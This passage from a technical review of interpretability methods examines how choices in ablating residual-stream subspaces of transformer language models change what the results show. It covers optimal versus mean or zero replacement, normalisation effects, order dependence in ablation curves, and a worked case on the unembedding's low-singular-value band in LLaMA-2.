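They argue for this by separating two kinds of damage, deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information about the text. Spoofing is misinformation: the replacement makes later layers process the text as if it were a different one, or puts the model in a state that never came up in training. Zero, mean and resample ablation all delete the same information, since none of the replacements depends on the text. If one of them does more damage than another, the excess must be spoofing. The least damaging replacement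 therefore gives the best available estimate of the damage from deletion alone. A random replacement can't have a lower expected loss than the best constant, because its expected loss is an average of the losses for different constants, and an average is never below its smallest term.

Li and Janson tested this on GPT-2 small using the indirect object identification task, in which two people are named, one of them is named again as giving something away, and the model should supply the other name. For example, it should complete "Anna and Paul met at the station, and Paul handed a ticket to" with "Anna". They ablated each attention head and feed-forward block in turn. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1 per cent as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7 per cent as much as resampling and 33.0 per cent as much as mean ablation. By their argument, spoofing accounts for about two-thirds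 of the damage measured by mean ablation for a typical component, and nearly nine-tenths of that measured by zero ablation.

They also compared each method with counterfactual ablation, which takes the replacement value from a sentence with the same wording but different names. Optimal ablation ranked the components most like counterfactual ablation did, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation.

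The choice of replacement value can reverse a conclusion. Earlier researchers had worked out by hand which connections in GPT-2 small perform this task. Li and Janson searched for better sets of connections, testing each set by ablating everything outside it. Under optimal ablation, the best set of the same size as the hand-made one resulted in 29 per cent less damage. Under the other methods, sets smaller than the hand-made one resulted in 84 to 85 per cent less. The hand-made set therefore looks nearly right under optimal ablation but poor under the other methods.

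These experiments removed whole components, not subspaces of the residual stream, but the same method applies to subspaces. The constant is fitted to data, so researchers should measure the damage on texts they didn't use to fit it.

The texts used to compute the replacement value matter as much as the formula. Suppose later layers use a subspace to determine whether to continue in French or English, and a researcher fits the constant on French text alone. The best constant is then the value that encodes "French". Inserting it does no damage on French text, so the subspace looks unnecessary even though the model uses it. A mean taken over French text has the same problem. The researcher has to compute the replacement from texts in both languages.

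Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, compared fixed replacements without any fitting. They overwrote a random half of the values that attention heads compute just before their output matrix. One of their replacements was each value's most common level, the peak of its distribution. The losses were:

| Replacement | OPT 1.3B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
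| None (intact model) | 2.24 | 1.89 |
| Most common value | 2.93 | 2.35 |
| Mean | 3.09 | 2.43 |
| Zero | 3.19 | 2.49 |
| Values from random or generated text | 4.26 to 4.89 | 4.52 to 5.88 |

The first three replacements give similar results because most of these values centre on zero, and in OPT the differences between them are about as large as those between random seeds. Resampling looks especially bad here partly because the other texts were random characters, random tokens or machine-written passages rather than ordinary sentences. Still, no replacement was best in every case. With 90 per cent of the values overwritten in RoBERTa, a model that fills in masked words, values from random tokens gave the lowest loss.

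Zero and the mean can differ much more in the residual stream than in this table, because a subspace may have a large constant component. Mean ablation is a reasonable default there. The optimal constant is worth the extra computation when mean ablation does a lot of damage and the researcher wants to know how much of that damage comes from spoofing.

### Scrambling instead of deleting

Another option is to keep the content of the subspace but rotate it by a random k × k rotation R:

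x′ = x − VVᵀx + VRVᵀx

Rotating the activation within the subspace preserves the length of both its component there and the whole vector. Replacing V with VR, by contrast, only changes the basis and leaves the projector unchanged. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) uses persistent rotations of the activation, and the next section covers its results.

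Scrambling with a fixed R destroys no information, since applying Rᵀ would restore the original and a probe trained on the scrambled activations could read them as well as before. It tests whether later layers depend on how the content is arranged. In a high-rank subspace, a random rotation is a larger change than zeroing, moving the content about √2 times as far. In a rank-one subspace, no rotation is possible, so scrambling can only flip the sign.

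### One layer or all of them

Suppose a researcher zeroes the subspace once, after block n. Writing f′ for the outputs of the later blocks in the ablated run, the part of the final stream that lies in the subspace is

VVᵀ(f′ₙ₊₁ + f′ₙ₊₂ + … + f′_N)

Deletion empties the subspace, but later blocks can write to it again. If someone deletes the direction for the text's language after layer 2, a block in layer 5 can recompute the language from the words and write it back. Many later blocks would have written to the subspace anyway. Some also write more because of the deletion, an effect called self-repair, and a later section gives measurements of it. A harmless early deletion therefore shows that the model could do without what the subspace held at that depth, but the model may still need the subspace later.

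A researcher can prevent this by repeating the removal at the input of every later block and again before the unembedding. If the replacement value is zero, editing the weights can have the same effect. The researcher multiplies the embedding and every matrix and bias that writes to the stream by I − VVᵀ, so that nothing enters the subspace. If the replacement value is the mean, each layer needs its own mean.

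Removal at every layer tests whether the model can work without the subspace. The damage is usually harder to interpret, because the same directions may carry different information in layer 4 and layer 20. Belrose and colleagues found that covariances grow more different with depth, which makes this likely. A compromise is to start the removal at layer n, continue it through the last layer, and repeat this for each n. The latest starting layer that still does damage shows how deep into the model the subspace is used.

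### Which token positions

Removing a subspace at every position tests whether the model needs it anywhere in the text. Removing it at one position tests what the subspace holds at that token, but attention can still copy the same information from positions where the subspace is intact.

An intervention can depend on a narrow choice of layer and position, as in indirect object identification. To pick the correct name in this task, GPT-2 small uses information about whether the repeated name came first or second in the sentence. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, used distributed alignment search to find a direction for this information at each layer and position, then copied its value from one sentence to another. At the last token, the copied value changed the answer as predicted about 11 per cent of the time before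 layer 8 and 69 per cent of the time after it. Earlier tokens carried almost none of this information. Even with a direction fitted across 16 of them at once, in layer 7, the answer changed as predicted only 3 per cent of the time. These experiments swapped values rather than deleting them, but a deletion one layer or one token too early would probably have had little effect too.

The replacement value also affects how sharply a location stands out. Li and Janson overwrote the subject of factual prompts ("The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of") in GPT-2 XL, then restored the original attention outputs at the last token, five layers at a time. When the replacement was an optimal constant, restoring layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6 per cent of the lost probability of the right answer. With random noise, which earlier work had used, no window of five attention layers recovered more than 20.2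 per cent. Windows centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered an average of 1.7 per cent with the constant and 7.0 per cent with noise. Noise therefore reduced the contrast between locations by lowering the highest recovery and raising the recovery in these weaker windows.

A researcher can also remove directions from what a single part of the model reads, leaving the stream intact. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) compares this with removal from the stream in small models trained on nested brackets, whose stream is 64 numbers wide. Removing probe-identified directions from the stream had a negligible effect on behaviour. This also held when the experimenters removed half of the stream's component along those directions, or one and a half times that component, which reverses its sign. Removing the corresponding components from the query and key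 vectors, which determine where attention goes, cut attention to the most recent unclosed bracket by 0.78 to 0.89.

However, the second operation may delete more than the first, because the query matrix can map several stream directions onto the same query direction. Removing that query direction removes the contributions of all those stream directions.

### The side effect of normalisation

As with the outlier coordinate in the previous section, normalisation stretches whatever a zeroing leaves behind. If the removed part held a share ρ of the squared length, the rest reaches the next block larger by a factor of

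1/√(1 − ρ)

For ρ = 0.9 this is 1/√0.1, or about 3.2. At 50 per cent the factor is 1.4, and at 99 per cent it is 10. (In a LayerNorm model the shares refer to the vector after the mean subtraction.)

Just before the unembedding, this stretching directly widens the gaps between tokens' scores. If the surviving part of the vector separates two tokens' scores by 1, the model gives the first token odds of 2.7 to 1 over the second. Removing 90 per cent of the squared length stretches that gap to 3.2 and raises the odds to about 24 to 1. This overconfidence alone can increase the loss, even if the deleted directions raised every token's score equally and so had no effect on the prediction.

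An earlier deletion also makes each later block's output about three times as large relative to the stream it is added to. Later blocks read a normalised vector, so their outputs keep roughly their usual size, but the stream is now about a third of its usual length.

Replacing the large component with its mean avoids most of the rescaling when that component is nearly constant, and scrambling avoids the change in length altogether. A more direct check is to run the deletion twice, once normally and once with each normalisation dividing by the value it used in the intact run. The difference between the two results is the effect of rescaling.

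### Changes of direction and changes of length

Deletion both shortens the vector and turns it. Removing 90 per cent of the squared length turns the vector by about 72 degrees. In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) measured the two effects separately. They moved the activations of Pythia-410M by a fixed distance, either by rotating them toward a random perpendicular direction at constant length or by changing only their length. They did this at every position in layers 8 to 15, where the vectors are typically 15 to 25 units long.

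| Distance moved | Rise in loss, length changed | Rise in loss, direction changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.368 |
| 5 | 0.700 | 3.757 |
| 20 | 5.433 | 7.750 |

At the smallest distance, rotating the vector did 42.9 times as much damage as changing its length, partly because the disturbance from a rotation grows more through the later layers. A rotation of 5 units at layer 8 grew to a displacement of 124 units by the final layer, compared with 39 for a change of length.

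Rotation and rescaling also caused damage through partly different components. Restoring the intact run's attention outputs undid 28.4 per cent of the damage from rotation and 15.2 per cent of the damage from rescaling. Restoring the LayerNorm outputs undid 13.7 and 29.9 per cent, respectively.

The order reversed on subject-verb agreement, where changes of length did more harm than changes of direction. The intact model preferred the grammatical sentence in 89.5 per cent of pairs that differ in agreement. At a distance of 5, accuracy fell to 69.1 per cent after changes of length but only to 87.9 per cent after changes of direction. This result needs replication, because it is odd that the rotated model still gets agreement right when its loss is so high. That loss, about 7.9 nats, corresponds to a typical probability of 1 in 2,600 for the correct token.

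The pattern doesn't hold for all transformers. In TinyLlama-1.1B, which uses RMSNorm, small changes to a vector's length did about five times as much damage as changes to its direction. Vardhan and Teja suspect that the type of normalisation explains the difference. But RMSNorm and LayerNorm both cancel a uniform rescaling before the vector enters the next block, so this can't be the whole explanation. A change of fixed size might also be a larger fraction of the vector's length in one model than in another.

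How much of the damage comes from shortening the vector depends on the model, so researchers who delete a large component should measure this in the model they are studying. If the deletion leaves the vector at 32 per cent of its length, they can instead multiply the intact vector by 0.32 and see how much of the damage still occurs.

### When a deletion switches something on

An intervention along one direction can also activate another that is normally inactive. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how this happens in patching, using two perpendicular directions. The "disconnected" direction varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The "dormant" direction would affect the output if it changed, but it stays constant on real inputs. Patching along the diagonal between them transfers part of the disconnected direction's variation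 to the dormant one.

Their toy network turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third, which is x. All the information reaches the output through the third value. If the input is 1 and we replace its hidden component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 with the one from an input of 5, the hidden values become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch produces the same output as an input of 5, even though it leaves the third value unchanged.

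They found the same thing in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. They used distributed alignment search to find one direction in the hidden activations of the layer 8 feed-forward block and another in the residual stream after it. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction of more than 100 per cent means that the model on average prefers the wrong name.

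| What they patched | Feed-forward activations | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of it that later components read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The full activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the feed-forward block, most of the effect of patching the direction depends on a part of it that the output matrix discards, and patching the entire activation has no such effect. The researchers found similar directions even after replacing the block's weights with random ones.

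Deletion can do the same. Makelov and colleagues don't give the following example, but it comes from the same algebra. Suppose the stream is (c, 0), where later layers ignore the first coordinate and read the second. Zeroing along (1, 1)/√2 subtracts (c/2, c/2) and leaves

(c/2, −c/2)

Deleting the direction changes the value that the later layers read from 0 to −c/2. This activates a signal that was inactive, and the resulting damage looks like evidence that the model was using the deleted direction.

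Deleting the first coordinate, the second, or both would have done nothing. One check is therefore to remove a larger subspace that contains S. If this does less damage than removing S alone, removing S probably activated something. Mean ablation avoids the problem only if c is the same on every text, because it then leaves the stream unchanged. If c varies, no constant replacement value removes the variation that now appears in the second coordinate.

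Some ways of choosing directions make the problem more likely. In this example, PCA would return the first coordinate, which is harmless to delete. Deleting a direction at an angle θ to the first coordinate changes what later layers read by −c cos θ sin θ, which is largest in magnitude at 45 degrees. A search for the most damaging direction, such as causal basis extraction, would therefore return the diagonal.

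*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls a direction, unit or subcircuit a "hidden pathway" if it is inactive on natural activations in some context but influences behaviour under an intervention. There is evidence that this happens with a close relative of zero ablation, x − (vᵀx)v, where v can have any length. Makelov and colleagues used this operation to imitate edits that make GPT-2 XL give a false answer to a factual prompt. When they kept only the part of v that the feed-forward output matrix reads, the edits almost entirely stopped working.

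The residual stream should be less exposed than feed-forward activations, for two reasons. In GPT-2 small, a feed-forward block has 3,072 hidden values and an output matrix that maps them to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on anything downstream. Makelov and colleagues looked for a similar subspace in the stream after layer 8 and found none that leaves all later components unaffected. The stream is also a bottleneck, because information at a given position can bypass a feed-forward block but not the stream. A signal found in the stream is therefore more likely to be the one the model uses.

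This lowers the risk but doesn't eliminate it. A given ability may depend on only a few attention heads, and a direction those heads don't read is effectively disconnected for that ability, even if other components read it. Makelov and colleagues therefore checked their residual-stream direction against the three heads known to copy the correct name, and found that 91 per cent of its length lay in the subspace those heads read.

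Wu and colleagues, several of whom developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary along directions that later weights ignore, and that a faithful direction can include some of that variation. They test the toy network's third value, which everyone agrees carries the signal, by keeping only its connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching 5 into 1 along this vector gives an output of only 1.8, so the genuine direction fails the test.

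That result depends on leaving the shortened vector at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues describe patching along the subspace it spans, which requires a unit vector. The output is then 5, so the genuine direction passes, but so does the illusory one. Because the toy network has a single output, the connected part of every direction lies along (0, 2, 1). Neither version of the test can separate good directions from bad ones in this network.

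Their objections to the GPT-2 experiments are stronger. They read the feed-forward patch's result as a failure to find anything, because the patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases. The model's preference can fall by about 50 per cent when a probability shifts only from 0.505 to 0.5025, with no change in behaviour. For the factual prompts, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so overfitting is a serious concern. In their own paper, Makelov and colleagues reply to the first objection by arguing that several components usually contribute to one signal, and that three with an effect of this size would be enough to change the answer.

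The two groups also disagree about what counts as an explanation. Makelov and colleagues concede that a rotation of the toy network's hidden values would make the illusory direction look like the genuine one. They rely on treating attention heads and feed-forward blocks as meaningful units whose activations shouldn't be mixed. Wu and colleagues regard the silent pathways as real facts about the network that a good method should discover. This dispute matters less for ablation than the algebra does. In the (c, 0) example, removing the diagonal makes the ability fail, so the diagonal is necessary in the narrow sense, even though the intact model never used it.

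## How much to remove and how to draw the curve

Researchers usually remove subspaces of many sizes. They delete progressively more directions from a ranked list and plot the loss or task score against the amount removed. The shape of this ablation curve depends on the model, but also on which end of the list they start from, how they measure the amount removed, and what they have already removed at each step.

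### Three sweeps

Suppose we rank the d directions of a stream. Removing the top k tests whether the model needs the highest-ranked directions. Removing the bottom k tests how many low-ranked directions the model can lose without harm. Keeping only the top k tests how few directions are enough.

Keeping the top k directions is the same operation as removing the bottom d − k, so the two sweeps produce the same curve, starting from opposite ends. Engineers who want to shrink a model look at the end where few directions have been removed, while researchers who want to know how many dimensions a computation requires often start at the end where few remain. Removing the top k gives a separate curve that can't be derived from the first.

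The threshold on a keep-only curve gives the position of the lowest-ranked direction that the model needs, which can be much larger than the number of directions it needs. For example, if a model has 100 directions and needs only directions 1 and 100, keeping the top k fails for every k below 100, even though the model needs only two directions.

GPT-2 needs some directions that are far down the variance ranking. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) reports the perplexity after projecting activations in blocks 3 to 8 onto their top principal components. The last column gives each result as a rise in loss.

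| Components kept, of 768 | Variance kept | Perplexity | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 | 4.29 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 | 2.41 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 | 1.13 |
| 768 (intact) | 100% | 47 | 0 |

Removing the last 0.1 per cent of the variance raises the loss by more than a nat. The pattern also appears at GPT-2's final layer, where keeping only the top 32 components raised perplexity from 29.3 to 269, according to *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026).

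GPT-2 may be an extreme case, though. The same study used the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², to measure how widely the variance is spread. This ratio equals n when n components share the variance equally. The ratio was 1.4 at the final layer of GPT-2 small, compared with 113, 23 and 31 in three other models. In those three, ranking directions by variance gave roughly the same subspaces as ranking them by their effect on the output.

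### The horizontal axis

The simplest horizontal axis is the number of directions removed. This number is exact, but it makes models of different widths hard to compare, because 40 directions are 5.2 per cent of GPT-2 small's stream and just under 1 per cent of a stream 4,096 wide. Dividing the number by the stream's width, d, corrects for this. Neither axis shows how far the deletion moved the activations, so some researchers plot the share of variance or squared length removed instead.

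The choice of horizontal axis can change the apparent shape of the curve. In the GPT-2 table, the top eight components make up 1 per cent of the directions but 95 per cent of the variance. The recovery in perplexity from 3,441 to 47 therefore spans almost the whole graph when plotted against the number of directions kept, but only the last 5 per cent when plotted against the share of variance kept.

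The share of variance also depends on which tokens the researcher counts, because some models produce extremely large activations at the first position of a text. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured the share held by the first principal component on texts of up to 128 tokens. Excluding the first position lowered this share from 96.66 to 3.89 per cent in GPT-2, but only from 92.41 to 88.16 per cent in Pythia-160M.

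This probably explains much of the GPT-2 keep-only result. If the leading components mainly separate the first token from the rest, keeping them preserves most of the variance but little of what distinguishes the other tokens from each other. A curve plotted against variance is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher reports whether the variance calculation included the first position and centred the activations.

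### What a random subspace removes

To judge whether a deletion removed a lot, we can compare it with the deletion of a random subspace of the same rank. Take any activation x and a randomly rotated basis of the whole stream. The squared components of x along the d axes add up to ‖x‖², and no axis is special, so each has an expected value of ‖x‖²/d. A random subspace of rank k contains k such axes, which gives

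E‖VVᵀx‖² = (k/d)‖x‖²

For 41 directions out of 4,096, the expected share is 41/4,096, or 1.00 per cent. Individual draws stay close to this average. The standard deviation of the share is

√[2k(d − k) / (d²(d + 2))]

which comes to 0.22 percentage points here. Removing 1 per cent of the squared length turns the vector by about 6 degrees, and the normalisation then stretches what remains by only half a per cent.

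Removing principal components can take away far more than removing the same number of random directions. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) examined six models with streams around 5,000 wide, including Llama-3.1-8B, whose width is 4,096. It scaled every activation to unit length, pooled all the layers, and found that the top 30 components accounted for 40 to 90 per cent of the variability, so the top 41 must account for at least as much. A random subspace would need about 1,640 of 4,096 directions to remove 40 per cent of the squared length, and about 3,690 to remove 90 per cent.

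Deleting the top 41 components moves a model's activations much further than deleting 41 random directions, even though both deletions have the same rank. If the first ruins the model and the second does nothing, the top components may carry something important, or the model may fail whenever an intervention moves its activations that far. The bottom 41 components, by contrast, hold no more variance than 41 random directions do on average, and usually much less. If deleting them does more damage than deleting random directions, the amount of variance removed can't be the reason.

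### Each step depends on the earlier ones

Let L(k) be the loss after removing the top k directions. The step at k, L(k) − L(k − 1), measures the effect of removing direction k from a model that has already lost the top k − 1 directions. This may differ greatly from the effect of removing direction k alone.

Suppose a model continues in French when the score a + b + 0.5 is positive and in English when it is negative, where a and b are the activations along two directions. On an English text both are −1, so the score is −1.5. Deleting either direction raises the score to −0.5, and the model still writes English. Deleting both raises it to 0.5, and the model switches to French. A researcher who deleted the directions one at a time would see the switch only at the second deletion, and would credit the effect to whichever direction they removed second.

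*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) proves that, in a simplified residual model, every single patch can flip the decision even when no single deletion does. The example above is one such case. If a French text has a = b = 1, copying either value alone into the English run gives a score of 0.5 and flips the answer.

Normalisation also makes the order of removal matter. Suppose ten directions hold 90 per cent of the squared length and an eleventh holds 1 per cent. Removing the eleventh first takes away 1 per cent of the squared length, but removing it after the other ten takes away 10 per cent of what is left, so the normalised vector that the next block reads changes much more.

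Some published sweeps assign roles to components without allowing for joint effects. In a case study on a multiple-choice question, *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) removes the top one, three and ten components at one layer. Without the first component, the model dropped its usual response format and answered directly. Without the first three, it wrote a rationale for each option, and removing the rest of the top ten changed little. The paper concludes that the second and third components play a key role in turning rationales into a conclusion. But the sweep removed these two only together with the first, so it measured their effect in a model whose behavior had already changed. Removing only the second and third would be a better test of their role. Later sections describe two more joint effects: a step in the last band of the unembedding's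 ranking, and a two-direction deletion that disrupts in-context copying.

An ablation curve can reverse, with accuracy recovering as more directions are removed. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) studies subspaces that encode the language of a text and tests them with probes trained before the deletion. In the model R1-Distill, one such probe had an accuracy of 0.925 with ten directions removed and 0.995 with 100 removed. Removing random directions left accuracy at 1.000 at every rank tested.

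This can happen because a linear probe adds up positive and negative contributions. Suppose the correct answer needs a positive total, and three directions contribute 3, −2 and 1. Deleting the first changes the total from 2 to −1, so the probe gets the answer wrong. Deleting the second as well leaves 1, and the probe is right again. Probes retrained after the deletions were at least 99.7 per cent accurate in every condition, so the language information was still there at ten directions, where the original probe's accuracy was low.

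If the order of removal is in doubt, a researcher can measure the effect of removing each direction alone and of removing it after all the others. If the two effects agree, each step of the curve is probably a fair guide to that direction's own effect. Otherwise, only the joint effect of removing the whole set is well defined.

### A threshold needs a tolerance

Researchers often reduce a curve to a single number, such as the smallest k that preserves performance, but that number depends on how much damage they accept. In the GPT-2 table, 64 components are enough for a tolerance of 2.5 nats and 256 for 1.2 nats, but 256 are too few for 1 nat. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that the stream of Llama-3.1-8B needs 96.9 per cent of its dimensions, but this figure depends on their requirement of 99 per cent recovery.

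A tolerance of zero can produce a very large subspace. *Each Llama3-8b text uses a different "random" subspace of the activation space* (tailcalled, LessWrong, 2024) reports a keep-only test on Llama-3-8B, whose stream is 4,096 wide. The model first continued a sentence about the meaning of life. A singular value decomposition of the vectors that its layers added to the stream then ranked the directions by size, much like PCA without centring. In a second run, each layer could write only along the top n directions. A search found that the text became at least as probable as under the intact model at n = 1,886, or 46 per cent of the width.

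The procedure leaves the initial embedding untouched, so 1,886 is the number of directions the layers needed for what they write to the stream, and the full stream may need more. The test also used the same text that had supplied the directions. When the model generated new text with its layers restricted to these directions, it still wrote about happiness, but its grammar broke down. Matching the intact model's probability on one passage was therefore a weak test of whether its other abilities had survived. The count also came from a binary search, which assumes that the curve crosses the threshold only once.

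The author saw signs of instability at intermediate ranks, between roughly 300 and 1,500 directions. The text remained improbable, and the vectors that the layers produced before projection became extremely large. At higher ranks, these vectors shrank abruptly and the text's probability recovered. The author's explanation is that the intact network suppresses some runaway process and the projection breaks this suppression. If so, part of the damage at these intermediate ranks comes from the runaway activations rather than directly from missing information about the text. Plotting the length of the residual stream vector next to the loss would make such a range easy to spot.

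Ranking the directions by the damage from removing each one alone made the curve less erratic, but the model needed more directions to reach reasonable performance. The effects of single deletions were a poor guide to which directions worked well together.

Four texts on different subjects needed an average of about 64 per cent of the dimensions. tailcalled measured the overlap between two of the subspaces by adding up the squared cosines between their axes. For random subspaces of ranks m and n, the baseline derived above predicts an overlap of mn/d, because an average fraction n/d of each of the m axes' squared length lies in the other subspace. Two random subspaces of rank 2,000 would share about 977 dimensions. The measured overlaps matched this formula to within about 1 per cent. In a larger run with 1,291 generated texts, about half or more of the texts used even the least-used direction,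 which tailcalled took as evidence that the model has no dimensions reserved for particular domains.

That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. Two subspaces that each fill 64 per cent of a space must share at least 28 per cent of it, so such a strict threshold leaves little room for specialised directions to show up. A short text also supplies only a few thousand vectors, too few to determine the lower directions in a ranking of 4,096 reliably, so those directions would look random. Most of the 1,291 texts were mathematics exercises, because the model tends to write these without a prompt. The author calls the work "kind of a null result", and notes that pooling the layers could hide directions whose meaning changes with depth.

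### Deleting from the low-variance end

Compression methods work at the end of the curve where only low-variance directions have been removed. SliceGPT (Ashkboos et al., 2024) runs uncentred PCA on the activations between blocks and deletes the components with the smallest eigenvalues. It then narrows the stream by deleting the corresponding rows of the matrices that read from the stream and the corresponding columns of the embedding and the matrices that write to it. Reducing the width from 4,096 to 3,072, for example, shrinks each of these matrices by a quarter.

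Each layer has its own principal components, so the method must convert the stream from one basis to the next. Ashkboos and colleagues do this by inserting the matrix Q₁ᵀQ₂ into the residual connection, where Q₁ and Q₂ hold the components of two successive layers, and slicing it on both sides. In the example, each inserted matrix adds about 9.4 million weights, which offsets part of the reduction in size.

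Slicing in this way minimises the change in the activations, not the rise in loss. *IrekoGPT* (2026), which builds on SliceGPT to make models whose width can be reduced after training, describes the slicing as keeping the first components at each layer and notes that each projection is built into the weights before the procedure moves to the next layer. The components at a later layer therefore come from a model that has already lost directions at earlier layers, which is another form of order dependence.

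If a sliced model still performs within the chosen tolerance, that is evidence that it can do without all the removed low-variance subspaces at once. It is weaker evidence about any single layer, because the method removes a different subspace at each layer and only a few of those removals may cause the damage.

### Total effect and effect per direction

A subspace can have a large effect because its directions matter a lot individually or because it contains thousands of them. Guda provides an unusually clear example. The study divides each activation into four perpendicular parts:

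- P is the component along the unembedding direction of the token the model is about to predict.
- D contains the top principal components, across prompts, of what remains after removing P.
- S contains the top components of what remains after removing D as well.
- F is everything else.

On short questions, D had about four directions and S about ten. F made up over 99 per cent of the dimensions in 16 of the 18 models and 98.99 per cent in the other two, according to Guda's LessWrong post on the study.

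The first experiment changed one part at a time, at a single layer about an eighth of the way through each of ten instruction-tuned models. It either scrambled the part while preserving its length, or halved it without changing its direction. Scrambling D or S meant randomly rotating its contents, while scrambling F meant shuffling its coordinates and randomly flipping their signs. The table gives the average KL divergence from the intact model's next-token prediction, in nats.

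| Part | Scrambled | Halved |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| D | 0.052 | 0.010 |
| S | 0.038 | 0.005 |
| F | 2.846 | 0.047 |

Scrambling F had 50 to 1,000 times as much effect as the interventions on D and S, but F has about 4,080 directions in a model 4,096 wide. Dividing the effects equally gives 0.0007 nats for each direction in F and 0.013 for each of the four in D, which is about 19 times as much. This is only a rough guide, because the effects of separate directions needn't add up. Still, it explains how scrambling four directions in D could have about the same effect as halving thousands in F.

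The total for F may also include damage unrelated to the information that varies between prompts. Guda subtracts the average activation before computing the axes of D and S, so most of that average probably ends up in F. Scrambling F then moves a large component of the stream that later layers normally receive unchanged from prompt to prompt.

The narrow parts look weak in this experiment partly because later layers repaired them. Scrambling D turned it by more than 100 degrees, but by the second-to-last layer it was within 2 degrees of its original direction in the seven models without a mixture-of-experts design. Guda therefore ran a second experiment that repeated the same rotation at every generated token, about 70 per cent of the way through the network, so fewer layers remained to repair the change. Each model continued 80 open-ended prompts for 64 tokens. Guda recorded the position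 of the first token that differed from the intact model's output, counting from zero.

| Scrambled subspace | Rank | Average first changed token | Different kind of response | Incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 12 | 1.17 | 42.3% | 6.1% |
| S | 16 | 5.63 | 8.8% | 4.0% |
| Top components of F | 33 to 51 | 6.52 | 6.5% | 9.0% |
| Random | 12 | 22.86 | 1.5% | 2.1% |

Scrambling D changed the first token in 64 per cent of cases. For instance, the model often stopped continuing a story and started commenting on it. After scrambling S, the output usually kept its framing, but its content changed a few tokens later. The top components of F behaved much like S, even though the method assigns them to a different part. Guda therefore treats the four parts as cuts through a continuous ranking, not as separate modules.

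The difference between D and the random subspace is good evidence that these 12 directions matter more than 12 arbitrary ones, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the size of the disturbance. A random subspace of rank 12 holds about 0.3 per cent of the squared length in a stream 4,096 wide, while the top components of F alone held 23 to 31 per cent of F's squared length. The control also has a lower rank than S or the top components of F. Even so, 29.2 per cent of the random scrambles changed the content of the response while preserving its framing. All the results in the second table come from a single depth.

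The directions in F also differ greatly in their effect, despite the low average. Guda ran another PCA on how F changes from one generated token to the next, and scrambled the top 64 directions (10 in Mistral 7B). This made 92.3 per cent of outputs incoherent, whereas scrambling the components of F that vary most between prompts made 9.0 per cent incoherent. Replacing all of F with its value from one token earlier changed the output by the second token for every prompt in all ten models. Some directions in F are therefore essential for generating text, but neither the total effect of F nor the average over its thousands of directions can identify them.

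## A worked case: the last five per cent of the unembedding spectrum

A sweep can clearly single out a small band of directions and still mislead a researcher about what the band does. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) found such a band in Meta's LLaMA-2 models, and its further tests changed the interpretation of the first result.

### The bands and the filters

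Most of the experiments use LLaMA-2 13B, which has 40 layers and a residual stream of 5,120 dimensions. Cancedda computed the singular vectors of the unembedding, sorted them from largest singular value to smallest, and split them into 20 bands of 256 directions. The last band contains the 5 per cent of directions with the least direct effect on the vocabulary scores. Cancedda calls it "dark" because methods that decode the stream through the unembedding, such as the logit lens, barely detect it.

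The weights show that some feed-forward blocks can write mostly into this band. Training might have diverted useless output there, where it does little harm. Cancedda had hoped for a more interesting explanation, that the model keeps long-range information about the text in the band so that it doesn't interfere with next-token prediction. If the band holds only useless output, deleting it shouldn't affect the loss.

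The first filter keeps only the first k bands, for each k from 1 to 20. Cancedda ran this sweep with the unembedding's bands and again with bands computed from the embedding matrix.

The second filter targets content that lies in the tails of both matrices. Let E and U be the projectors onto the bands after the kth in the embedding's and the unembedding's rankings. The filter is

x′ = x − UEx

One filter projects the vector onto the embedding's tail (the last 5 per cent of its spectrum), projects the result onto the unembedding's tail, and subtracts the result of that second projection from the original vector. This usually removes less than either projection alone. If the two tails were unrelated, the double projection would retain about 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent, of a typical vector's squared length. For comparison, a third filter deletes 5 per cent of the directions in a random basis,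 which removes 5 per cent of the squared length on average.

Cancedda applied the filters either to the output of one feed-forward block or to the whole stream after one layer. Cancedda measured the loss on 405 English web prompts with 13,268 tokens in total, or about 33 each.

### A step at the end of the curve

Filtering the feed-forward blocks in layers 0 and 3 did far more damage than filtering any other feed-forward block. (Cancedda counts layers from zero, so layer 3 is the fourth.) For the layer 3 block, the loss stayed high until the filter restored the last band, regardless of which matrix the bands came from. The double filter also did more damage than the random one at every setting.

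In layer 0, by contrast, the loss with the unembedding's bands began to recover steadily once the filter kept about 40 per cent of the directions, and the double filter did about as much damage as the random one. So not every important block produces the late step.

Cancedda found the same pattern when filtering the whole stream. Even a mild filter after layer 3 raised the loss considerably, and the double filter did more harm than the random one up to about layers 20 to 25.

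These results show that the model needs the band at these depths, so the band does not hold only noise. They do not show that the band stores important content about the text, although Xu's argument that small singular values can still matter for choosing between likely tokens would be a reason to think it does.

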